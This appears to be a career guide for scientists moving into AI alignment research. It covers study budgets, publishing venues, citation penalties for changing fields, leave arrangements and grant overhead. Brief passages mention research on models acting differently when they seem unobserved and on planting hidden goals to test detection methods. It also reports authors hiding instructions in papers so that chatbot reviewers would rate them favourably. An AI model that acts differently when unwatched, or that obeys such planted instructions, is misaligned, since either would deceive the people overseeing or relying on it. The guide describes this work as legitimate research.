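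For many questions, a delay of six months or a year in getting access to a new model matters little. The median project that Hao and colleagues surveyed took about four months, not counting any wait for publication, so a model that was the newest when a study began has often been superseded by the time anyone reads the results. A psychologist who studies how people check AI's work needs a model that makes plausible mistakes, and older models work well for this. Someone developing a method for finding hidden goals can plant one in an open-weight model and check whether the method finds it, which isn't possible with a frontier model whose hidden goals, if it has any, are unknown.

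The gap between open-weight and frontier models matters more for behaviour that appears only above some level of ability. A model that can't tell when it is being tested can't behave well just for the test, so a study of weaker models could miss the problem. The gap also matters more for claims about a particular company's product, since its training may differ from that of any open-weight model. Outside researchers can partly address this by testing several open-weight models of increasing ability. If a behaviour grows stronger with each one, it is probably worth checking in a frontier model, which may require only paid queries.

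### A budget for one small study

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. She writes 200 short scenarios, each in two versions, one of which mentions that someone will review the answer. She runs each version 50 times, for a total of 20,000 queries. If each query uses 1,000 tokens of instructions and 2,000 of reasoning and reply, the study takes 20 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens. She then repeats it on an open-weight model that fits on four rented GPUs, to look for differences in the model's internal state.

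The prices here are round assumptions, so anyone planning a study will need the providers' current rates. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) put the cost of reserving eight GPUs online for five years at about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU per hour. The GPU price used here is higher to allow for a short rental.

| Item | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a frontier model | 20 million tokens in, 40 million out | $5 and $25 per million | $1,100 |
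| Rented GPUs for the open-weight model | 4 GPUs for 3 days | $2.50 per GPU per hour | $720 |
| Pilot runs and repeats | Half as much again | | $910 |
| Two assistants to grade a sample of answers | 40 hours in total | $25 per hour | $1,000 |
| Total | | | $3,730 |

Leaving out the open-weight comparison and the human graders, and using a model at half the price, would reduce the cost to about $825, including pilot runs. That fits an estimate in *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics. One of them put computational work at "less than a thousand dollars per paper". Another had planned a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant.

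The contrast exaggerates how much cheaper computational work is. Each figure is one person's estimate, and the lower one probably leaves out salaries. Hao and colleagues found a median of four contributors per project. If four people each spend a quarter of their time on a project for four months, it takes four months of full-time salary, which costs far more than the queries.

Human studies also vary widely in price. If the psychologist paid 400 people online to judge the model's answers, at $16 each including the recruitment site's fee, this would add $6,400 and bring her total to about $10,100. That is about a thirtieth of the price of the neuroscience study, and she might be able to pay for it from an existing research budget.

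## Publishing the work and having one's methods accepted

The psychologist who spent $10,100 on her study now has to decide where to publish it. Promotion committees in psychology, biology and economics mostly count journal articles, while machine-learning researchers care more about papers at a few large conferences. Alignment researchers use those conferences too, but much of what they discuss first appears in preprints (papers posted online before review) or forum posts. Most committees in other sciences would give little credit for either.

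A journal editor asks two or three specialists for reports, and the author may revise the paper several times before a decision. At a machine-learning conference, thousands of reviewers work on the same schedule, and many of them have submitted papers of their own. Authors get about a week to reply to the reviews, and after a rejection they must start again elsewhere. arXiv moderators check that a paper belongs on the server but not that its results are correct. On a forum, readers vote and comment after a post is published.

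Waiting times vary as much as the reviewing does. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, included a special track on alignment in its 2025 and 2026 conferences. For the 2026 conference, full papers were due by August 1, 2025, and final decisions came on November 8. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, set a deadline of May 6, 2026 and promised decisions on September 24, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, an unofficial list of deadlines. Non-members who submit a post to the Alignment Forum get an answer within three days, according to the forum's *AF Non Member Submission Success*. The new Alignment Journal plans to give its reviewers a nominal four weeks.

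| Where | Who judges the work | Time to a decision | Likely credit in another science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal in the home field | Two or three specialists | Often several months for the first reports; revisions can add a year | Full |
| NeurIPS | Reviewers drawn largely from the authors | 20 weeks | Some, if colleagues know the conference |
| AAAI alignment track | Conference reviewers | 14 weeks; the first rejections come after six | Some, if colleagues know the conference |
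| Alignment Journal | Paid specialists | At least four weeks, unless reviewers finish early | Uncertain, because it is new |
| arXiv | Moderators, for relevance only | Usually a few days | Little until a journal takes the paper |
| Alignment Forum | Moderators and members, then readers | Up to three days | Almost none |

### Why much alignment work skips journals

Marius Hobbhahn has complained that even the quickest conferences take three months. AAAI takes about that long, and NeurIPS takes nearly five months. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who thinks AGI will take off within two years may also feel they should be acting instead of "standing around writing". Faster review would not persuade such a person to publish, because preparing the paper takes time too.

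In 2023 David Krueger reported on LessWrong the reasons that alignment researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first reason should worry an outside researcher most, because people who write only for colleagues have little reason to explain their terms to outsiders, and so few outsiders join them. Not knowing how to write machine-learning papers is easier to fix, and a biologist with a hundred papers in another format has the same problem.

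Conference review also has a poor reputation among the people who go through it. Transformer reports that unpaid, overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviewing. ICML, another large conference, has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell chatbots to review them favourably. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, says people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference begins.

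An alignment researcher at a non-profit loses little by not publishing in journals, but a psychology professor loses much more. Her promotion committee can't tell who checked a forum post, and the main citation databases don't index it. This hurts her more if she has already lost citations by changing topic. The lack of outside scrutiny also harms the whole field, because an error that most forum users share can last a long time.

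### Getting onto the Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum's managers chose a website over a journal because it offers immediate publication, ratings from many readers and easy linking, according to the forum's 2021 page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. The forum had 50 to 100 members at the time. Members can post and comment without review, and they can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum.

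Alignment Forum membership takes more than a job in alignment. Several existing members have to be excited about a person's work, and people usually achieve that by writing good posts on LessWrong until members promote them. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an older LessWrong thread, someone who handled applications said that people could also get in by attending a suitable event or by having a name the reviewer recognised from alignment work. Being well known in another field, such as biology, would not count.

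*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* includes the account of a doctoral student in interpretability who applied twice for membership in 2020 and heard nothing. A co-author who was already a member reached a moderator, who suggested posting on LessWrong and having the post promoted. The pair posted through the co-author's account, so the student could not answer comments on their joint work.

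Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly to the Alignment Forum and, if a post is accepted, join the discussion of it. This removes most of the practical barrier for an outside researcher. The remaining drawback is that a submission appears immediately on LessWrong, where anyone can comment on it while the moderators decide whether to accept it. A senior scientist used to private referees' reports may prefer to email a first draft to two or three alignment researchers.

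### When a company has to approve the paper

Outside researchers who work with a company's staff may need the company's approval to publish. The former employee who described OpenAI's review process to Transformer said it affects which projects people take on, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company won't approve. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about publishing around 2022, when both began to sell products. Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure. This evidence comes from a few people, mostly at one company, so other companies may be stricter or more relaxed.

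A professor can protect her ability to publish by agreeing on terms with the sponsor before the work starts. The agreement should say who may ask for changes, on what grounds, and after how many weeks she can publish anyway. Many universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication outright, which gives her more bargaining power than an independent researcher has. The terms matter most if a doctoral student is involved, because a slow review by the sponsor's communications department could delay the thesis.

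### Whether the field accepts human-subject methods

Publishing a paper is of limited use if alignment researchers don't trust its methods. The best evidence on this comes from Bo and colleagues, who studied how researchers in AI safety and ethics view research on human subjects. They recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI (IASEAI), contacting attendees who had at least one published paper or a senior post. They also recruited through social media and searched Google Scholar for people who had written influential papers.

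Of the 93 survey respondents, Bo and colleagues classed 32 as technical, 26 as sociotechnical (studying AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 as working on governance and 10 as normative, which covers ethics and philosophy. About 71% worked in academia. Respondents had spent an average of 4.4 years on the subject. Six of the 17 interviewees were technical researchers.

Respondents rated how far twelve barriers had affected their own human-subject research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

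| Barrier | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Preference not to do such research | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Poor fit with their other methods | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.2 | 1.1 |
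| Effect on publication | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Ethics compliance | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Publication and career rank near the bottom, but this is weak evidence that publishing norms hardly matter. The sample is again people already in the field, most of them in university posts, so it leaves out scientists who stayed away because the work wouldn't count toward promotion. The question was also about barriers to human-subject research, so we can learn little from it about barriers to alignment work in general.

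Some individuals faced greater difficulties than the averages suggest. One doctoral student in a theoretical group told Bo and colleagues that she avoided human studies because people in her field would think she was there only as a woman doing "'woman' research". She also struggled with the incompatible publication norms of theoretical AI and human-computer interaction. Another student described making a thesis look like ordinary AI research to satisfy an adviser, while fitting in the questions the student thought important.

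Some of the higher ratings are encouraging for an established psychologist, because technical researchers report uncertainty about methods and trouble with ethics rules, and she dealt with both years ago. Non-profits and companies often lack an ethics board. One manager at a non-profit pays for student fellowships at universities, partly so that research with human participants happens under a university's ethical oversight. A psychologist with a laboratory and a participant pool has something to offer a collaborator, though technical researchers collaborate across disciplines less often than the others do.

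Bo and colleagues also asked respondents how useful human methods, such as testing a safety measure with users, would be compared with alternatives, such as building an automated benchmark. The four scenarios included the erosion of people's skills and human extinction. When a risk was serious and already present, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points higher than the alternatives. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, and 0.33 points smaller when the risk lay in the future.

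Subtracting both figures leaves 0.09, so technical researchers would see the two approaches as nearly equal for a serious future risk such as extinction. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the two effects simply add together. It still suggests that a psychologist's methods will seem least special on the topic that worries many alignment researchers most.

Some of the objections are sound. Interviewees complained of poorly controlled experiments, of studies that measure "trust in AI" badly, and of companies updating models faster than anyone can recruit participants. Other objections came from unfamiliarity. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, while a sociotechnical researcher said colleagues fail to see how much they can learn from careful work with ten people. Several interviewees reported a preference for "uplift"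 studies, controlled experiments that measure how much AI improves people's performance, so an experimental psychologist will probably have an easier time than an anthropologist.

The interviewees had volunteered and were probably more favorable toward human research than their peers. The paper's authors all do such research, so they also had a stake in the answer.

### A proposed code of evidence

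Scientists from fields with strict standards may find that alignment papers fall short of what their own field would accept. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code of eight principles. Under this code, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release code and data, report failures as well as successes, and claim no more than their evidence supports. For any major safety claim, they would also commission a separate team to replicate the work and try to break the result.

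The requirements increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an idea need only label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify releasing a model must meet all eight principles. Authors may withhold dangerous details or trade secrets, but they must record what they withheld and why. They can publish a redacted version, share the withheld material with vetted outsiders, or release it later.

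Navaie tried out the code by scoring eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. All eight scored 0 for full reporting and for accounting for uncertainty. He writes that independent verification also scored near zero, but its average in his table is 0.75 or 1 for three of the four groups of papers. A second person checked only three papers. In his separate pilot of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations, but only one met his standard for openness about materials.

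Navaie calls the code a proposal that still needs validation. He recognizes that a company would hesitate to adopt it alone, since it would bear the burden of hostile replication while its competitors moved ahead. He therefore wants conferences or regulators to require the code, and funders to set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

Researchers with Hilton's two-year timeline in mind would presumably see all this as further delay. That objection is reasonable for early ideas, which is why the code places few requirements on them. The case for delay is much stronger when a company uses a paper to argue that its model is safe to release. Psychologists and medical researchers, who already register studies and replicate one another's work, would find the code familiar, and adopting it would make their training more valuable in alignment.

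### New venues

A few venues offer reviewed publication to people who work on alignment. One is the AAAI track, though the conference has become very crowded, and AAAI reports nearly 29,000 submissions to its main track for 2026. Another is IASEAI's annual conference, which began in 2025 and brings safety and ethics researchers together. Some of Bo's interviewees valued it, but one said that this year's attempts at bridging "didn't quite work", and another said that safety groups had the money and the presence.

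The Alignment Journal is the most direct attempt to address these publishing barriers. It began inviting papers in September 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its eight senior editors include Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who left a permanent university post for alignment research. Philanthropic donors fund the journal. The editors plan to give each paper a permanent identifier and the journal a standard serial number so that universities can recognise its articles. They had not set a target acceptance rate when they announced their plans, and the journal has no track record from which to estimate the actual rate.

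The Alignment Journal plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and lets people nominate themselves, so a scientist could learn the field by reviewing before writing anything for it. Reviewers would earn roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one suggested scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if the reviewer submitted it a week early. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money, and the editors admit that payment may look odd to other academics.

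One reviewer of each accepted paper also writes a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. The editors tested this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. In one summary, the reviewer praised a paper on decision theory for clarifying concepts but warned that readers hoping for surprising theorems might find the proofs an anticlimax. A promotion committee that can't judge an alignment paper could learn a good deal from such a summary. One drawback of the journal's openness is that it lists manuscripts under review on its website, so colleagues can work out when one wasn't accepted.

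The Alignment Journal's editors welcome work that links alignment to game theory, statistical physics, moral philosophy or the design of voting and market rules, but for now they are unlikely to review work on human-AI interaction, cognitive science, mathematical psychology or governance. They worry about the reputation of a new field. In a discussion about including philosophy, Riedel, one of the two managing editors, wrote that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning".

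### Getting two papers from one project

An outside researcher can often avoid choosing between audiences by planning two papers from the start. The psychologist's study, for example, covers both the model and the 400 people who judged its answers. The part about the model could become a conference paper or a forum post, and the part about the judges could become a psychology article on how people detect evasive answers.

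Neither part fits the Alignment Journal as it stands. The editors are unlikely to review the human part, and they reject tests of a model's behaviour that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems, but they want a claim that would still matter if the model tested were no longer in use. She might predict which features of a situation make any model act as though it is being watched, then test the prediction on several models. Psychology reviewers would probably prefer that version too, since they have little interest in the behaviour of one company's chatbot.

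Economists and theorists have an easier time publishing. An economist might prove a result about clients who consult several experts with the same blind spots. An economics journal could publish the general theorem, and an alignment paper could apply it to copies of one model that check each other's work. Established journals have also published articles on AI risk. Bo and colleagues cite a 2026 article in Science in which Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI makes people less inclined to help others and more dependent on it. Bo and colleagues also cite a 2025 article in Philosophical Studies on two types of existential risk from AI.

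The two papers have to differ in substance, because most journals refuse work that has appeared elsewhere. The Alignment Journal accepts extended versions of conference papers if the authors declare the earlier version and add something significant, such as new theoretical results. Adding proofs omitted from the earlier version doesn't count. The journal also requires a preprint under the authors' names, so researchers should check that the journal in their home field allows preprints before posting one.

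Splitting a project into one paper for the researcher's own field and one for alignment fails most often when only one of them contains anything new. If economists already know the theorem, only the alignment paper is new, and the economist gets little credit in economics. If the model does nothing unexpected, alignment readers may lose interest even if the human data are good.

Slow peer review can also make a requested experiment impossible. A psychology referee might ask for one more experimental condition 14 months after submission, when the company has already withdrawn the model. Using an open-weight model avoids this problem.

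## Deciding how far to leave the home field

An outside researcher who gets two papers from each project, one in each field, can work on alignment for years without giving up credit in their home field. But this is tiring, and someone who enjoys the alignment work will eventually wonder about dropping the other half. How much they would lose depends on how well researchers usually do after changing subject and how easily they can go back.

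### The pivot penalty

Researchers who change subject are usually cited less for their new work. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers 25.8 million scientific papers published between 1970 and 2015. It compares how far each paper moved from its authors' earlier work, which it calls the "pivot", with how often other researchers cited the paper.

The pivot score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the journals a paper cites with the journals its authors cited before. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites entirely different journals scores 1. Suppose a psychologist's earlier papers took 80% of their references from journal A and 20% from journal B. If her new paper takes half its references from A and half from a new source, C, it scores about 0.31. If only a fifth come from A and the rest from C, it scores about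 0.76. (The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, a standard way to compare proportions.)

Hill and colleagues found that 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest.

Part of this gap could exist because weaker researchers change subject more often. Hill and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's papers with one another, and the gap shrank. Researchers were about 2.1 percentage points above the average rate when they stayed closest to their earlier work and about 1.8 points below it when they moved furthest.

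If an average of 5% of papers are highly cited, a researcher can expect about 1.4 highly cited papers from 20 written close to the home field and about 0.6 from 20 written far from it. If the papers' outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one highly cited paper falls from about 77% to 48%. The average loss is less than one highly cited paper, but a promotion or a fellowship can depend on that paper.

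Preprints with the largest pivots were also 35% less likely to be published than those with the smallest. If the same gap applied to the psychologist's work, the effort that would produce 20 published papers in her home field would produce 13 elsewhere, including about 0.4 highly cited papers. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate results.

People also choose when to change subject, and may do so because they have run out of ideas, so Hill and colleagues looked at events that researchers didn't choose. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who had built on it may have to move to other topics, even though they did nothing wrong. These scientists moved further than comparable researchers did, and their work then had less impact. The same penalty appeared when COVID-19 drew researchers to a new topic, even though demand for the research was enormous.

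Larger teams, research funding and longer careers did not remove the penalty for researchers who move into new fields. The penalty has grown over time, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, which summarizes a Nature editorial calling for universities and funders to reward exploration.

### What the penalty leaves out

A typical paper from 2020 had a pivot score of 0.60, but that doesn't mean its author was most of the way into another field. Scientists cite a different mix of journals from one paper to the next even when their subject hardly changes. The score also ignores methods, so a psychologist who runs the same kind of experiment as before but cites machine-learning conferences and preprints would appear to have moved a long way.

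Hill and colleagues followed papers rather than careers, so their figures mix researchers who made one excursion and returned to their own field with researchers who were starting a permanent move. If someone keeps publishing on alignment, each new paper counts as a smaller pivot because their earlier work now includes alignment. It is unclear how long such a person takes to recover, or whether they ever do.

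A referee for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes reviews of working papers, praised the study's data but had similar reservations. The referee thought that the study did too little to explore the benefits of pivoting, that the rewards might come later, and that fields might be a better basis for the measure than journals.

Citation counts also don't capture much of what attracts people to alignment. A biologist who moves because she fears a catastrophe would probably accept fewer citations in exchange for a result that changed how a company tests its models, though her promotion committee might not.

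### When staying put costs more

Keeping to old topics can have drawbacks too. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine-learning venues in the decade before the deep-learning boom. The boom began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals at recognising images. Scientists who stuck to their old topics published more papers, but from 2013 onward their work had less impact. Scientists who were already successful or belonged to established teams were slower to change topics.

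Most of these scientists changed topic only moderately, even though citations per author kept rising for those who went further. Bao and colleagues suggest that bigger changes reduced scientists' output and ran into institutional obstacles. Funders, for example, tend to recognise a new approach more slowly than journals and conferences do, so they may penalise a change that journals and conferences reward.

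The two studies are compatible because the machine-learning scientists stayed within a field whose own conferences had begun to favour deep learning, whereas Hill and colleagues averaged over all kinds of moves. Bao and colleagues limit their conclusions to such fast changes. A machine-learning specialist considering alignment may be in a similar position now, given the growth in safety papers at the largest conferences. Psychology and biology have had no comparable shift, and departments in those fields will judge a researcher mostly by publications in their own journals.

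Mid-career scientists may have a slight advantage in changing topic. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists change topic less often than others in the first 12 years of their careers, but more often after that. This is a correlation, and productive senior scientists may branch out more because they have secure posts and large groups.

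### The price of changing direction

Grants can persuade scientists to change direction, but it takes a lot of money. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. Myers looked at how close each scientist's earlier work was to the topic and whether they applied, to infer how much potential funding it took to make up for the trouble of changing.

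He estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%. (His scale differs from the pivot score, so this is not a pivot of 0.3.) That figure takes the chance of winning into account. At the Alignment Project's success rate, an application for its largest grant was worth about £77,000 on average, yet hundreds of people and teams applied. Many of them were probably close to the topic already, or cared about it for reasons other than money.

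Myers's figure comes from biomedical scientists, who often have expensive laboratories to convert. A theorist who needs little more than time and a collaborator should be much cheaper to persuade, though nobody seems to have measured this for alignment.

Scientists also tend to drift back to their home field. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of NIH budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. He was surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists specifically for changing topics. Fellowships such as MATS's now partly fill this gap by paying people while they learn a new field.

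### Whether a contact in the new field helps

Hill and colleagues found that larger teams don't remove the pivot penalty, but a larger team may not include anyone who knows the new field. The closest evidence on the value of including such a person comes from students. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. About 38.5% of applicants wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree.

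Changing subject lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 0.8 percentage points on average, against an overall admission rate of 15%. This 5.3% reduction is roughly the same as the effect of an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a referee who had published in the target field.

That last result is only suggestive, as it was statistically significant on two measures of distance between subjects but not on the main one. Students who get such a letter have usually worked with the referee already, so the letter may reflect their preparation as much as the referee's influence. Still, the result supports finding an alignment collaborator before making a large move. A collaborator can point out a missing citation or outdated method that would lead a reviewer to reject the paper.

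The same study found that students who changed subject were less likely to graduate at any given time, by about 10.7% for the average change, and that they didn't make up for it with more publications or citations. This is a concern for professors who want to turn a laboratory toward alignment. A student who enters a psychology programme and then writes an alignment thesis isn't in quite the same position, but she could face similar delays, and she has no permanent post to fall back on if the topic turns out badly.

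### Four ways to leave

The arrangement a researcher chooses affects how much they lose and when. The table below gives common terms, which vary a good deal between universities and countries.

| Arrangement | What the researcher loses at the start | What goes later | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabbatical, usually a term or a year | Little beyond daily contact with students and colleagues | Little, if it ends on time | The post is waiting; many universities require a period of service afterwards |
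| Unpaid leave, often one or two years | University salary and often pension contributions | Active supervision of students; new papers in the home field, once those in progress have come out | Return by the agreed date or resign |
| Joint post | One or more days a week of home-field research | Projects that need someone full-time | Part of the post remains; going back to full-time may need the university's consent |
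| Resignation | The permanent post, the laboratory and usually the university's grants | A recent publication record in the home field, within two or three years | An open competition for a new post |

An active grant can limit time away sooner than people expect. US federal rules generally require the funder's approval if a project's leader will be away from it for more than three months or will cut their time on it by a quarter. A professor with an active federal grant should therefore talk to the funder before accepting a year at an alignment organisation.

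Each employer in a joint post can come to expect most of a person's week, even though the arrangement looks like the safest compromise. It helps to fix the split in advance, as Scott Aaronson did when he reserved 30% of his time for UT Austin during his leave at OpenAI.

### How often people come back

There appear to be no figures on alignment researchers who return to their old fields. Studies of scientists in general suggest that most people who leave universities stay away. Øye (2025) followed researchers with doctorates who worked at Norwegian universities, research institutes or hospitals in 2012 or 2015 (*Forskermobilitet i akademia*, Statistics Norway). Most never left, and only 11% to 18% of those who did had returned by 2023.

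Returns from private companies were especially rare. Øye puts them at 0.5% to 1%, probably as a share of everyone in the study, since he also reports that 75% to 81% of those who went to the private sector did not return. Somewhat more people came back from government jobs. If the same holds elsewhere, it may be easier to return from a body such as UK AISI than from a company.

These figures don't measure how many people tried to return. Some had moved abroad, others had found work they preferred, often with better pay, and some may have retired. An outside researcher who wants to return might have better odds than the figures suggest, but would be competing with people who spent those years publishing in the field.

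American data show more movement in both directions. *Labor Force Transitions of U.S.-Trained Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tracked people who earned doctorates between 2009 and 2013. From 2015 to 2019, about 9% moved out of academia and about 5% moved in. Some of those who moved in were presumably taking their first university job since their doctorate, and all of them were much younger than a typical professor.

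AI researchers move mainly from universities to industry, but *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that a fair number go the other way. It suggests that some may have disliked working in industry, but does not test this. Their skills were in high demand at universities too, and a historian or an ecologist who returns after four years away may not find the same demand.

The job market has also become worse for anyone planning to resign now and return later. Moore and Bharat (2026), in *Ten simple rules for designing your career pivot*, describe cuts to research funding and fewer academic openings, which affect scientists at every career stage. They see this as a possible reason to leave, and for some people it will be, but it also makes a permanent post harder to replace.

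People who resign can keep the option of returning by sitting on thesis committees, writing grant applications with university colleagues and finishing at least one paper a year in their home field. The new employer may want that time, so this is worth raising before signing a contract.

### What career advisers see

Leaving a field permanently usually involves a long job search. Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals who wanted to work on AI risk. The advisers describe rejection as normal, since a single post can attract hundreds of applicants and sometimes more than a thousand. One person spoke to about 100 people before finding a suitable role, though others needed only a few conversations. Another set monthly targets of five rejected applications and five unanswered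 messages, to make failure feel like progress.

Many of the people Successif advises have long been experts and suddenly feel ignorant. Some believe they are too old to change, or feel guilty about leaving a team. The advisers find that people often respond by taking more courses than they need, because studying is more comfortable than applying for jobs or showing unfinished work to strangers. Successif's advisers recommend small projects instead, such as replicating a paper or attempting an open question.

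One advisee volunteered for four organisations, none of which had advertised for help. The commitments ranged from a two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months, and the advisee was later invited onto an advisory board. A senior scientist could similarly advise a non-profit on experimental design or on research with human participants, which many technical groups have little experience of.

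This evidence is more useful for learning how to search for a job than for judging the chance of finding one. Successif doesn't report what share of its advisees found work, and it has an interest in telling encouraging stories. Its examples include a school principal who was offered a research manager's job at an AI governance think tank and a designer who became a project director at an alignment organisation. None of them is a professor who went on to lead alignment research, so the same approach may not lead a scientist to a research post.

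### A staged plan

Most outside researchers can postpone the decision to leave and learn a good deal in the meantime. The plan below takes about three years. Each stage ends with a reason to stop, and someone who stops keeps what they have gained.

1. **A month on one question.** Try a candidate problem using the test described earlier. Stop if two or three candidates fail, and keep the notes.
2. **One study from the home field, within the first year.** Work with an alignment collaborator and plan a paper for each audience. Stop if nobody in alignment would do anything differently because of the result, or if the work was a chore. The home-field paper still counts.
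3. **A term or a sabbatical, in the second year.** Spend it with an alignment group, and leave at least one home-field project running. Go back on the agreed date unless there is now a second question worth pursuing, preferably one that you thought of yourself.
4. **Unpaid leave or a joint post, in the third year.** Get the return date, the status of grants and the supervision of students in writing first. Decide whether to go back at least six months before the leave ends, so that the department can plan and you can still prepare your teaching.
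5. **Resignation, if it is still necessary.** Resign only if the new work needs all of your time and has several years of funding, and if you would accept never getting the old post back. A researcher who can do the work from a university has little reason to take this step.

New doctoral students should not depend on the plan before its fourth stage. If a student wants to work on alignment earlier, a co-supervisor in an established area gives them another way to finish their doctorate.

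Someone without a permanent post can skip the parts about leave, but has to be stricter about money. A researcher on a fixed-term contract might do the first two stages and then apply for both home-field and alignment posts, since they give up less by resigning when the job is about to end anyway.

### If there is little time

People who expect transformative AI within a few years object that a plan like this wastes most of the time available. Suppose a researcher gives alignment a tenth of her time in the first year, half in the second and all of it from the third. If only three years matter, she contributes 1.6 years of work and loses almost half of what she could have done full time. If 20 years matter, she loses about 7%.

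Her choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks a short deadline is. She has good reason to compress the plan if she expects AGI within two years, and much less if she expects it around 2050.

But resigning at once would save less time than the calculation suggests, because the researcher would still have to find a post and then spend months learning the field while producing little. The pivot penalty also suggests that work far from a person's expertise is often weaker. If only two or three years are left, retraining may take too long to be worthwhile, and a senior psychologist might do more good by designing experiments for an existing alignment team straight away, which she could do without leaving her university.

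The objection applies most strongly to waiting for permission. Sabbaticals often require a year's notice, and a researcher can spend that year just reading. She can apply for leave during the first stage instead of the third, and withdraw the application if the early work goes badly. She can also start the first study while still testing other questions. Tsimerman made the move within months, but he had already followed the subject for ten years.

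A plan with many stopping points also makes it easy to stop for bad reasons, such as a dull month or a sceptical colleague. Successif's warning about endless courses applies here, because a cautious professor could stay in the first two stages for years and regard it as preparation. Setting a date for each decision reduces that risk, especially if the alignment collaborator knows the date too.

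## Paying for the work through a university

The psychologist could pay for one $10,100 study from an existing research budget. To hire a postdoctoral researcher for the next one, or to have a term without teaching, she will need a grant, which will normally go through her university while she keeps her post. AI safety donors and government agencies pay universities on very different terms, so a professor can win a grant from an AI safety donor and then find her university reluctant to accept it.

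### How a university grant works

Professors write grant proposals, but universities submit them and receive the money. Good Science Project's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs* explains that the recipient of a US federal grant is the institution, not the researcher. Funders therefore check the institution first. For Britain's Alignment Project, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* defines an academic institution as one that can receive money from its own country's research agency, such as the NIH or NSF in the United States. Someone authorized to commit the university, usually in its research office, must also approve the application.

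The direct costs in a budget are those of the project itself, such as salaries, payments to participants, computing and travel. Indirect costs, or overhead, are for things that many projects share, such as buildings, electricity, accountants and the ethics board. Professors plan the direct costs, and the research office adds the overhead as a percentage. Statecraft's *How to Save Science Funding* gives the example of a $1 million experiment on cancer in mice for which the university receives $1.5 million.

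The US government began paying overhead during the Second World War, at a flat 50% of direct costs for universities and 100% for companies, according to NBER's *Indirect Cost Recovery in Research Funding*. Each university now negotiates its own rate, based on audited costs. A professor at the University of Chicago gives its rate as 64% (*The University of Chicago takes an institutional position*, Why Evolution Is True, 2025), so a project there with $2 million in direct costs could bring in another $1.28 million in overhead.

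*Indirect Cost Recovery in US Innovation Policy* finds that more than 350 institutions negotiated an average indirect cost rate of 58% with the NIH but received an average of 42%. One reason is that federal rules exempt some direct costs from the calculation, typically expensive equipment, students' tuition and most of the money passed on to other institutions.

Grants also pay part of many professors' salaries. US universities often pay professors for nine months of the year, and professors use grants to cover their summer salary or to buy time away from teaching. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 of the largest American research universities. The professors' average salary was about $157,000, of which $25,000 was "soft money" that they had to raise themselves.

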